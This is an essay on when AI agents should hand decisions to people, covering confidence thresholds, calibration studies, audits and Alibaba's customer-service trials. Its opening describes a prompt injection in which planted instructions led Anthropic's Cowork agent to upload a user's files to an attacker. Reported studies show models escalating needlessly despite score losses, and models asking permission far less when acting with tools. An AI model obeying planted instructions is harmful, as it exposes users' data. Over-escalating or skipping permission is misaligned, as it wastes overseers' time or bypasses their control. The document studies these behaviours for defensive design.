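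But an agent can't do important work, such as repairing a live service, without access to important systems. Sandboxes also need new settings whenever the agent takes on a new kind of task, and they can still let harmful actions through. Anthropic describes an attack on its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, in which planted instructions led the agent to upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the agent needed to contact Anthropic's servers to work. A reviewer that checked the purpose of the upload might have stopped it.

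The two methods therefore cover different failures. Restricting access limits the damage from mistakes that reviewers miss, and review guards against harmful uses of the access the agent needs. When a firm can do the job with less access, Willison's order of priorities is safer, because withholding a permission always blocks the actions that require it, while a reviewer may let a harmful one through.

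### Whether anyone is still watching

The fourth view depends on people stepping in, but they have less to hold their attention as the software improves. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's own site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, keeps three or four sessions running at once and checks in when needed. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three sets of proposed changes in the morning. Nobody was in a position to interrupt the agent overnight, so his role had become inspecting the result. Inspecting afterward works for code that has yet to go live, but it is too late for a message already sent.

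Anthropic has called watching and interrupting "fallible" as well. It depends on users being technical and attentive enough to notice an agent going off course, which gets harder as commands grow more complicated and several agents work together. In the same article, Anthropic argued that office workers who use Cowork shouldn't have to judge technical commands. Extending auto mode to Anthropic's other apps spares them decisions they can't make well, but it also leaves many of the people expected to step in with little idea what a problem looks like. People who seldom intervene may also lose the skill to do so.

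Supporters can reply that automated review should be compared with the supervision people actually provide. In Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers, software stopped far more planted dangerous commands than people did. An automated reviewer also doesn't get tired over a long session.

Even enthusiastic users keep some decisions for themselves. Zhou goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, and he reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, who works on cloud systems at the payroll company Gusto, checks each step by hand when an agent is changing live infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. Anthropic also recommends manual checks for high-stakes changes to live systems.

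## Whether a good threshold can be set in practice

The threshold formula fits on one line, but a firm can't use it without knowing how likely the agent is to be right, what a mistake costs and what a review costs. The firm also needs enough staff to review the cases that fall below the threshold.

### What models do when they decide for themselves

The easiest approach is to let the agent decide when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this on eight language models, using decisions that people had already made: whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred.

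Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and predicted the outcome. It also received a hint about how predictable such cases were, for instance that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to act on it or escalate. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which a line fitted to its escalation rates crosses 50%. The last column below gives the cost ratio that each threshold implies.

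| Model | Implicit threshold | A mistake counts as |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 reviews |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite number |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no finite number |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted escalation rate never drops to one half, so the model would escalate most cases even if the hint ruled out a mistake. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicts its threshold. Some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased, so a single threshold makes them look more consistent than they were.

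To estimate the models' confidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and worked out what accuracy would have produced the resulting escalation rate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%), that figure was higher than the model's real accuracy. An overconfident model could still escalate often, as Mixtral 8x7B did despite having the highest average inferred confidence, 97%. The method infers confidence from behaviour, so anything else that makes a model escalate less without a hint would look like overconfidence.

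The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the costs had almost no effect unless it could also reason about them. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

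Fine-tuning appeared to solve the problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that converted the accuracy in the hint to an error rate, multiplied it by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of one review. With a hint of 91% and a ratio of 4, the expected cost of acting is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 of a review, so the model should act. After training, the model chose correctly in nearly every test, at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

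But the hint gives the model its accuracy, which an agent at work doesn't know. Without the hint, the trained model went through the same steps with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and made the right choice about 84% of the time. Even that figure overstates the model's ability, because at most cost ratios any guess in that range leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 50 the threshold is 98%, so the model escalates whether it guesses 75% or 85%. At a ratio of 4 the guess matters, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught it to apply the formula, but not to estimate its own accuracy.

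### Newer models and the same choice

In a November 2026 test, models asked for help even when doing so could only lower their score. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that they could answer themselves or pass to an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source, but using the expert brought a penalty for the wait and sometimes a fee as well. In the harshest version, the wait penalty was 1.5 points, so a correct expert answer scored −0.5 at best, while a wrong answer from the model scored 0.

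All seven open-weight models studied closely still asked, in between 21% and 94% of trials. In a wider run of 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, 16 clearly asked more than half the time at the same waiting cost. Four of the seven open-weight models asked more often once there was a small charge for asking. With no charge, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6.

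The difficulty seems to lie in combining the numbers. The seven models could nearly always pick the larger of two numbers, but when they had to work from accuracies and a cost, they chose the better action only 59% to 69% of the time. When they were given the expected score of each action, they chose correctly 83% to almost 100% of the time. But adding expected scores to real questions made models worse at answering them.

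These seven models are small and had to choose without reasoning, so the strongest agents may do much better. A simple remedy for any model is to make the comparison outside it. In a separate test with eight models, an ordinary rule compared each model's confidence with the value of asking. Using the same answers, the rule scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. A rule that used only each model's average accuracy did just as well, so a firm may not need a separate confidence figure for every case.

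Larger models have some of the same weaknesses. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) let GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inspect safety evidence before deciding whether to deploy something. The models inspected far more when the possible harm was severe, and less when inspection was expensive. But although the chance of a problem matters as much as the size of the harm in the threshold formula, raising the stated chance from 10% to 70% changed how often they inspected by at most 21 percentage points.

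An agent's caution in a test may also differ greatly from its caution at work. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models short scenarios in which an agent might need permission, such as permanently deleting a file. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite said it would ask the user in 47.5% of cases when judging a proposed action, but asked in only 4.2% when carrying out the same tasks with tools. All ten models asked less often when acting. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but the results are a good reason to test an agent with its real tools and instructions.

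The wording of a decision also affects whether a model acts. Presenting the same decision in five equivalent formats changed how often a model chose to act by 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. With an explicit written rule, the three models that Pochampally tested made the right choice at least 97% of the time. This supports using approval rules rather than confidence thresholds, though many of those test cases were simple. It also suggests that, where a threshold is used, the agent should supply a confidence figure and ordinary code should check whether it is high enough.

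### Getting a useful confidence figure

Developers publish little to help a firm interpret such a figure. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports of major models released since GPT-4, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found none that measured how well confidence matched correctness, so a firm has to measure this itself.

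Some current models' stated confidence is fairly close to their accuracy. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 19 language models on 15 text-labelling tasks, such as rating how polite a message is. On a typical task, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 6.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 23.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with little reasoning.

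Overconfidence is easier to correct when the scores are spread out. In one test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in them averaged 98.5%, but only 83% were right. If answers like these concerned the $40 credit with the $4 review, where the threshold is 0.90, the agent would act on all of them and lose an average of $6.80 a case. If the firm lowered all their scores to 83%, they would all go to staff. Nearly all of the model's answers had scores in this narrow range, so the firm would have little basis for choosing which ones to check.

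It therefore matters whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry. On the 87 conjectures it then attempted, the estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, which is useful but leaves many failures ranked above successes.

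A firm can correct confidence scores that rank cases reasonably well. Suppose staff check 200 answers that the agent gave with 95% confidence and find 170 of them right. The firm then treats a stated 95% on that kind of case as 85%, which is below the threshold for the credit. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, and recommends this kind of correction.

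A correction that works for one task may fail on the next. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe that picks from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each. When it labelled empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev was at least 90% confident on 78% of the items but got only 38% of those right. They expected it to be badly calibrated on Indian English dialect too, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy there was only 6 percentage points. They recommend checking a small labelled sample for each task before trusting any confidence threshold.

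A model with a low average gap can still be badly overconfident on some questions. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a gap of 5 percentage points for Jev on a broader set of questions, against 12 and 13 for two GPT-6 models run without reasoning. But in puzzles with known odds, Jev gave the most likely option a probability of 89% on average, when the true figure was 36%. It usually picked the right option but greatly overstated its probability. A support agent could make the same mistake when a contract is ambiguous, which is when a person's judgment would be most useful.

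Long tasks are harder still, because the firm wants the warning early, before the agent has spent an hour on the wrong approach. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked five open-weight models for their confidence at every step of difficult research tasks. At the last step, confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals tested did better than 0.60. The agents kept switching from one line of search to another, so their confidence often concerned a line they would soon abandon.

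The evidence conflicts, however, on when an agent's confidence best predicts success. In Kaddour, Patel and colleagues' *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), estimates made before the work started tended to separate successes from failures better than a review at the end, though not always by a significant margin. The agents were also badly overconfident, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Training may help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a reliable early signal, even from a weak agent, after training that rewarded agents at each step for confidence that matched the task's eventual outcome. A firm whose agents lack such training should be wary of formulas that depend on their confidence partway through a task. If it waits for the final confidence score, it needs to hold back payments and messages until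 then.

### A second model that predicts mistakes

A firm can also train a separate program to predict when the agent is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* did this for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post or video breaks a rule. The program combined three kinds of signal:

- The probabilities behind the answer. If the model gave "yes" a 51% chance and "no" 49%, the answer was nearly a toss-up.
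- The confidence the model stated in words or numbers.
- Whether the model had marked the case as inconclusive, either because evidence was missing or because the rule didn't cover it.

The last signal also helps decide who should get a case. A case with missing evidence can go to a senior reviewer, while a gap in the rules should go to whoever writes them.

The program was a simple statistical model trained on about 3,500 labelled examples for text and 800 for video. The probabilities were the most useful signal for most models, and leaving out the stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%. However, a firm may not be able to get those probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki used 19 language models, and none of the services they accessed them through returned usable probabilities.

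The study could easily calculate the cost of a review from reviewers' pay. It based the cost of a mistake on an estimate of how much future business the company would lose from customers who left over undetected errors. That estimate depends on a forecast of why customers leave. The study also used the same cost for every mistake, although it acknowledges that real costs vary with severity.

For GPT-4o-mini on text, the reported cost fell 71%, from $132 with the best simple confidence threshold to $38. Never reviewing anything would have cost $127.

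These savings are overstated because the study's cost formula credits each caught mistake twice. It leaves caught mistakes out of the total and then also subtracts their value. The published figures imply that 148 reviews caught about 100 of the 150 mistakes. The reviews cost $80, at about 54 cents each, and the 50 missed mistakes cost another $42, at about 85 cents each. The total of $122 is only $5 less than the cost of never reviewing anything. For videos, the study reported that costs fell from $42 to $22, but with the same correction they rise to about $56.

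The program was still good at finding mistakes. About two-thirds of the cases it sent to reviewers contained mistakes, compared with roughly one in six of all cases. It saved so little money because a review cost 64% as much as a mistake. If a review had cost $4 and a mistake $40, the same 148 reviews would have cost $592 and prevented $4,000 in losses. Before paying for a better predictor, a firm should work out whether a perfect one would save enough to be worthwhile.

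### When staff can review only so many cases

In practice, a firm has a fixed number of staff on a given day, so it may not be able to review as many cases as the formula recommends. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases a day and staff have time to review 800. The firm can rank the cases by confidence and send the least certain 8% to staff. This requires a sensible ranking, but not accurate probabilities or a price for mistakes.

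Judging whether 800 is the right number of reviews requires accurate confidence figures. Suppose the figures are accurate and the ranking puts the cut-off at 0.70. A case at the cut-off then has a 30% chance of being wrong. If a mistake costs $40, leaving that case to the agent costs $12 on average, while a review costs $4. One more review would therefore save a net $8 on average, assuming that reviewers catch every mistake.

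Extra reviews save more than they cost until the cut-off reaches 0.90, where a review prevents an average loss of $4, the same as its cost. If another 1,200 cases a day fall between 0.70 and 0.90, with an average confidence of 0.80, reviewing them all would cost $4,800 and prevent $9,600 in losses. If the cut-off were 0.95, reviewing a case at that confidence level would prevent an average loss of only $2, and staff could spend their time better on other work.

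Until the firm hires more people, it should treat each review as costing $12, because reviewing one case means leaving another unreviewed. Putting $12 into the threshold formula gives 0.70, the same cut-off as the ranking. Before adding a new type of case to the queue, a manager should check whether each review would prevent at least $12 in losses.

Ranking by confidence alone works only if all mistakes cost about the same. If they don't, the firm should rank cases by expected loss, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost. A $400 refund with a 10% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $40, so a person should review it before a $20 credit with a 40% chance of being wrong, which has an expected loss of $8.

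Cases also arrive throughout the day, so the firm can't wait until evening to rank them. It can start with yesterday's cut-off and lower it if the queue grows. But the agent may be least reliable on the busiest days, for example during an outage that nobody has explained to it. On such a day, the firm can keep reviewing 800 cases and leave riskier ones to the agent, or keep the cut-off fixed and make customers wait. It should choose between these in advance and watch how far the cut-off moves, since a sudden fall is a good reason to call in more staff.

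### Checking the cases nobody escalated

The firm needs to have staff check a random sample of the cases the agent handled alone, because escalated cases and complaints don't reveal most of the agent's confident mistakes.

The sample of conversations that staff review has to be random, because any other method relies on a guess about where the mistakes are. If staff pick conversations that look odd, they will miss a fluent answer that quotes last year's refund policy.

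Suppose staff audit 400 such cases and find 12 mistakes, an estimated error rate of 3%. Another random sample of 400 would probably give a somewhat different rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 5%. If the agent handles 9,200 cases a day on its own, that means between about 180 and 460 mistakes a day. The firm would need about four times as many audits to halve the width of that range.

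The firm should compare the 3% error rate with the rate implied by the agent's confidence scores. If the agent's confidence averaged 97% in these cases, it was about right overall. If it averaged 99.5%, the agent made six times as many mistakes as its scores implied, and the firm should correct the scores before relying on the threshold.

These audits lose money if they are judged as ordinary reviews. Each one costs $4 and finds an average of $1.20 in mistakes, so the firm pays a net $1,120 for the information it gets from 400 audits. Spread over a five-day week, the audits also take up 80 of the 800 daily reviews. This use of money and time seems reasonable, since the mistakes the audits measure cost around $11,000 a day.

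An overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one type of case. If 20 of the 400 cases were billing disputes and 5 of those were wrong, the agent may be getting a quarter of all billing disputes wrong even though its overall rate looks fine. Twenty cases are too few to be sure, so the firm should audit more billing disputes, then weight the results by how common such disputes are when it calculates the overall rate. Auditors should also work out their own answer before they see the agent's, or they may approve mistakes for the same reasons that reviewers do.

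Random audits can't show that a disaster is rare enough to ignore. If 400 audits turn up no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. To be similarly sure that an agent destroys data less than once in a million actions, a firm would have to audit about three million actions and find no cases.

### Resetting the threshold

Because calibration varies so much between tasks, each type of case needs its own correction. The firm might find that when the agent states 95% confidence, it is right 93% of the time on credits but only 70% of the time on technical faults. A single cut-off at a stated 95% would then let the agent act on faults it gets wrong nearly a third of the time. If the firm has too few audited cases of some type to correct the scores, it can use average accuracy instead, as the successful simple rule in the test by You and colleagues did. The agent then handles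 the types on which it is accurate enough, and staff handle the others until more evidence comes in.

A threshold that works for one model may not work for its replacement. A firm that let the model decide when to escalate and replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would get far more escalations without changing its policy. Keeping the threshold in code prevents that, but the new model may express confidence differently, so that its 95% means what the old model's 85% did. Rewriting the agent's instructions can have a similar effect, given how much wording changed the models' choices in Pochampally's tests.

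The firm should therefore keep its audited cases, with the correct answers, and run every new model or set of instructions on them before customers see it. This takes little staff time except where the new model gives an answer that nobody has judged yet. The stored cases will gradually go out of date as products and policies change, so the random audits need to continue, with more of them in the first weeks after a change.

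A firm can also reset a threshold too often. If one audit finds mistakes in 3% of 400 cases and the next finds them in 4%, chance could easily explain the difference. A firm that adjusts its threshold after every such change will mostly be reacting to noise. It can instead wait for a larger change or combine several audits, unless one of the mistakes is serious enough to need fixing at once.

### When no reviewer answers

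When a case crosses the threshold, the agent asks a person, but nobody may be there to reply at three in the morning. If the agent treats silence as approval, it will go ahead with exactly the cases the firm judged too risky for it. Waiting indefinitely also does harm, sometimes more than going ahead without approval.

The firm can compare these costs in advance for each type of case. If the agent is 85% sure about a $40 credit, acting alone costs $6 on average. If the review costs $4 and a night's delay costs the customer the equivalent of $1, waiting costs $5, so the agent should leave the credit until morning. A customer reporting a stolen card can't wait that long, so the agent should freeze the card, which staff can reverse, and leave the decision about disputed payments to a person.

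By default, an agent should not take an irreversible action until a person answers, however long the wait. It can carry on with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. It should tell the customer that the case is waiting and when someone will look at it, but only if the case is in a queue that staff read. If nobody answers by the deadline, the request should go to a second person.

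The firm should count unanswered requests too. If staff regularly fail to answer a fifth of them, the threshold requires more reviewers than the firm employs. The firm can hire more people, or lower the threshold and accept more mistakes on the cases where they do the least harm.

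## Whether escalation makes customers more satisfied

Under the cost formulas, an escalation is worthwhile if it prevents a mistake that costs more than the person's time. Customers also care about how long they wait and how they are treated, so a firm with a well-chosen threshold can still annoy them. Most people in Gartner's survey wanted access to a person, but a survey can't show whether handing customers to a person makes them more satisfied. The best evidence on that comes from the Taobao experiment by Wang and colleagues, because staff were randomly assigned to work with or without an agent.

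### How the Taobao experiment worked

In August 2024, Taobao's owner, Alibaba, randomly split 647 support workers into two groups. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them supervised an AI agent alongside their usual chats, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the trial, which served as a baseline.

Software sorted incoming chats by type. The agent could attempt standard problems by following written procedures, and everything else went to staff. Only 5.8% of chats were standard. In the control group, staff handled the standard chats too, which allows a direct comparison with the agent. One worker was responsible for each of the agent's chats and could watch it on a separate screen, but typically had about three chats open at once.

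Two programs monitored the agent's conversations. One tracked what the customer wanted and flagged requests the agent couldn't handle. Wang and colleagues call these handoffs technical escalations. The other flagged signs of frustration or doubt about the service, which led to emotional escalations. Either flag passed the chat to the responsible worker, who finished it. Workers could also take over without a flag.

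Alibaba paid these workers, who were remote freelancers, per chat. For chats outside the agent's range, it multiplied that pay by a quality bonus. For standard chats, it paid by volume, whether the worker or the agent handled them, and the quality bonus seems not to have applied. A worker who took over from the agent to help an angry customer therefore earned about the same as one who let the agent finish.

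### Faster chats and lower ratings

Standard chats became 16.8% shorter when the agent handled them under supervision, but customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. The chats that the same workers handled themselves became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Across all chats, duration fell by 3.2%, and neither ratings nor repeat contacts changed significantly.

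The overall result looks harmless mainly because the agent handled so few of the chats. If both effects on ratings stayed the same as the agent took over more chats, the average rating would drop below its old level once the agent's share passed about 18%, since 0.18 × 0.412 roughly equals 0.82 × 0.091. This estimate is rough because staff with fewer chats might improve further.

Wang and colleagues attribute the better ratings on chats that staff handled themselves to attention. Workers with an AI agent switched away from these chats less often. But they spent only about six seconds less away from each chat, compared with an average time away of 213 seconds. That difference seems too small to explain all of the improvement in ratings.

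Despite the headline result, the agent may also have solved fewer problems than staff did. Repeat contacts about standard problems rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But when Wang and colleagues grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

### Four ways a chat could end

To find out where the ratings fell, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by how they ended. They paired each one with a similar chat that a control worker had handled from start to finish. The table shows the difference between the two.

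| How the agent's chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within seven days | Rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
| Takeover by staff | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

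The durations here differ from the published ones because Wang and colleagues measured duration in logarithms and read the differences as percentages, which is nearly right only for small changes. Their 64.6% reduction for chats with no escalation is actually about 48%, and their 16.8% reduction for all standard chats is about 15.5%.

Nearly two-thirds of the agent's chats were handed to a person, and those customers spent longer in the chat than they would have if they had started with staff. The rest finished in about half the time. In experiments by Kagan and colleagues, people avoided this kind of risk, where a chat might be shorter but might also take longer.

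Technical escalations, in which a person took over because the agent had reached its limits, worked best. Customers were as satisfied as if they had dealt with staff throughout, but their conversations took longer. A firm that can recognise these requests at the outset should send them straight to staff, since the agent's attempt only added time.

When a chat was not escalated, customers came back about as often as they did after talking to staff, so the agent was apparently solving as many problems. They still gave it much lower ratings, a problem that measuring accuracy alone would miss. Weighted by share of chats, this group accounts for roughly two-thirds of the agent's total loss in ratings, and emotional escalations for less than a fifth. Improving how staff handle escalated chats would therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

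Wang and colleagues suspect that the way the agent communicated lowered its ratings. Its customers may also have already been tired of dealing with machines. Before the trial, people reached Taobao's staff only after an older, rule-based chatbot had failed to help them. If that was still true during the trial, the agent was the second machine they dealt with, and an agent that answers first might get better ratings.

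### Why late rescues fail

The monitoring program flagged emotional escalations after frustration had built up, whereas technical escalations and takeovers by staff tended to happen earlier, when customers were only mildly annoyed. Wang and colleagues then used a language model to score the content of the messages staff sent once they had the chat.

| After the person took over | Technical escalation | Emotional escalation | Takeover by staff |
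|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the person sent | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Person's share of all exchanges in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Chats in which the person took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Quality of solutions, from 1 to 3 | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Empathy, from 1 to 3 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

Staff were as polite to angry customers as to anyone else, but they sent fewer messages and did less to resolve the problem. Wang and colleagues link this to learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying after learning that effort makes no difference. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that staff put in less effort because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

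Some of these measures are weaker evidence than others. A person who joins late will have a smaller share of the exchanges however hard they work, and the difference in reply times between emotional and technical escalations could be chance. The drop in initiative from 58% to 44% is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show what the workers were thinking.

The workers may have had nothing to offer. They followed the same written procedures as the agent, so if those ruled out a refund, a worker could only repeat the refusal. The same rule would then have caused both the customer's anger and the worker's passivity. In the refund dispute over the outage, a manager who can grant a small credit might do more good than a front-line worker who steps in three minutes sooner.

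Pay may also have mattered, though it can't by itself explain why staff worked harder on technical escalations, since the same terms applied to both kinds of escalation. But staff had little financial reason to persist with a customer they seemed to have already lost. Lu suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for staff who deal with frustrated customers. A bonus for rescued chats would be an obvious incentive to test.

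### Comparing angry customers with calm ones

Alibaba randomised the workers but not the escalations. The overall drop of 0.412 points is therefore solid evidence of the agent's effect on ratings, but the four-way comparison depends on how well Wang and colleagues matched the chats. They matched on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's past performance, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message. All twelve were fixed by the start of the chat, whereas the anger that defines an emotional escalation developed later.

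Suppose 100 customers start out alike, but 10 of them will get angry whoever serves them. Calm customers give a rating of 4 and angry ones a rating of 2. If staff serve all 100, the average is 3.8. A group of only the angry customers averages 2, which is 1.8 points below the matched customers served by staff, even if the agent did nothing wrong. Some of the 0.93-point drop after emotional escalations must come from comparing angry customers with a mostly calm group. A fairer comparison would be with customers who became angry while talking to staff.

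The bias is in the opposite direction for chats that nobody escalated. This group excludes customers whose frustration the software detected, so its ratings should be higher than those of the matched chats. They were instead 0.86 points lower, so the matching probably doesn't explain the agent's poor ratings in this group.

Takeovers by staff are the hardest to interpret because workers chose which chats to enter. They may have picked the ones they thought they could save, or the most difficult ones, in which case the results understate how much they helped. Alibaba didn't record their reasons. Early intervention probably helps, but this comparison can't show how much.

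The agent also dates from 2024 and could attempt only the simplest problems on one shopping platform. Newer agents should reach their technical limits less often. But customers may still rate chats with no escalation lower than chats with staff, because the low ratings in 2024 came without any clear rise in unsolved problems.

### Keeping staff in the conversation

A firm can also leave a person in charge of every conversation and have AI draft suggestions for that person. Customers then never need a handoff from the agent, although they may still have to go through a chatbot before reaching the person.

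Alibaba tried this a few months before it tested the supervised agent. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied about 2.56 million chats and 5,940 support staff with less than a year's experience. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, 2,895 of the staff, chosen at random, had an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Staff could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. They used a suggestion in about 22% of chats.

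Giving staff access to the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.042 points and cut the share of dissatisfied customers by 1.2 percentage points, from 35%. Staff identified problems 7.9% faster, but whole chats were only 1.1% shorter, and repeat contacts within three days didn't change. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave staff no new powers, so they could explain a refusal better but not reverse it.

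The effect varied widely between workers. Among the fifth of staff with the lowest earlier ratings, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.812 points. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.283 points and slightly increased repeat contacts. The best workers spent more time in other chats when they used the assistant, and replied more slowly as a result.

These figures may exaggerate the contrast. People chosen for unusually low ratings in one month usually do better in the next, with or without help, and people chosen for high ratings tend to slip back. Comparing staff who had the assistant with similar staff who didn't should remove this effect. But the weakest group's ratings rose from 2.18 to 2.98 in total, almost exactly the gain that Ni and colleagues credit to the assistant. That would mean similar staff without the assistant hardly improved, which would be surprising.

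An earlier experiment at another company also supports using AI to help staff. Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, analysed 256,934 chats from December 2020 to November 2021. The company gave staff access to suggested replies on different dates, so those still waiting served as the comparison. When staff had the suggestions, customers' sentiment scores improved by 0.46 points more between their first and last messages. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study, *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the 138 staff replied 22% faster and their messages showed more empathy.

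The suggestions did little for customers with repeat complaints. Many of those complaints came from recurring failures such as late deliveries, which no reply could fix. This matches the result at Alibaba, where customers liked the service more but came back just as often.

AI can also reduce escalations from human support staff to their managers. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2023), support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour, and their customers asked for a manager less often. In the refund dispute, a clearer first explanation might have kept the customer from demanding a manager.

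None of these studies compares an assistant with a supervised agent on the same chats. Alibaba's two trials used different staff and covered different kinds of problem. The assistant's trial covered after-sales issues such as returns and refunds, whereas 73% of the chats the agent finished alone were about payments. Even so, ratings rose with the assistant and fell with the agent. The assistant also saved less staff time, because a person still has to attend every chat, and at Alibaba those chats were barely shorter. A firm that chooses assistants over agents is therefore mostly spending more on staff to get higher satisfaction, unless its staff improve as much as those in *Generative AI at Work*.

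### When a chat ends without a person

Firms usually know how many chats their agents escalate, but they can't infer much about satisfaction from that figure. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) reports that agents on its platform passed 32% of customer service chats to staff, and that this rate held steady from February 2025 to April 2026 while the number of chats grew enormously. The company describes the rest ("7 out of 10") as solved and presents the steady rate as a sign that quality hasn't suffered.

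The other 68% is only a containment rate, though, and may include many customers who gave up. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults in which more than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes before walking away. Parloa, which sells such systems, commissioned the poll, and people may be more patient in practice than they claim.

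A steady rate can also hide changes that offset each other. The average agent in Salesforce's data could use six skills by the end of 2025, up from two at the start of the year. An unchanged rate would be an improvement if customers brought harder problems as a result, but it could mean worse service if firms made the route to staff harder to find. The data also include only businesses that had agents running every month, so they leave out any firm that dropped its agent because customers hated it.

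Many callers hang up before an escalation rule can help them. *AI Customer Service Shift* (2026), a news agency report, says the company Upfirst analyzed more than 450,000 calls to 503 AI receptionists and found that most hang-ups came in the first seconds, before the caller had dealt with the AI. Receptionists that could transfer calls had fewer hang-ups, but the businesses that allow transfers may differ in other ways, and all the AI settings together explained only about 13% of the variation in hang-ups.

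The Taobao data suggest that a firm should report both repeat contacts and customer ratings alongside its escalation rate, because either measure alone would have been misleading in this case. Judged by repeat contacts, the agent's solo chats were about as effective as chats with staff, but customers rated them lower.

### When to hand over

To reach customers before they lose patience, a firm can make its monitoring program more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms. At Taobao, about 86 in every 1,000 of the agent's chats ended in an emotional escalation. If an earlier flag caught 80% of these (69 chats) and also went off in 10% of the other 914 (91 chats), staff would reach 69 customers sooner but make up to 91 extra takeovers. At $4 each, those takeovers would cost $364, or a little over $5 for every customer reached earlier.

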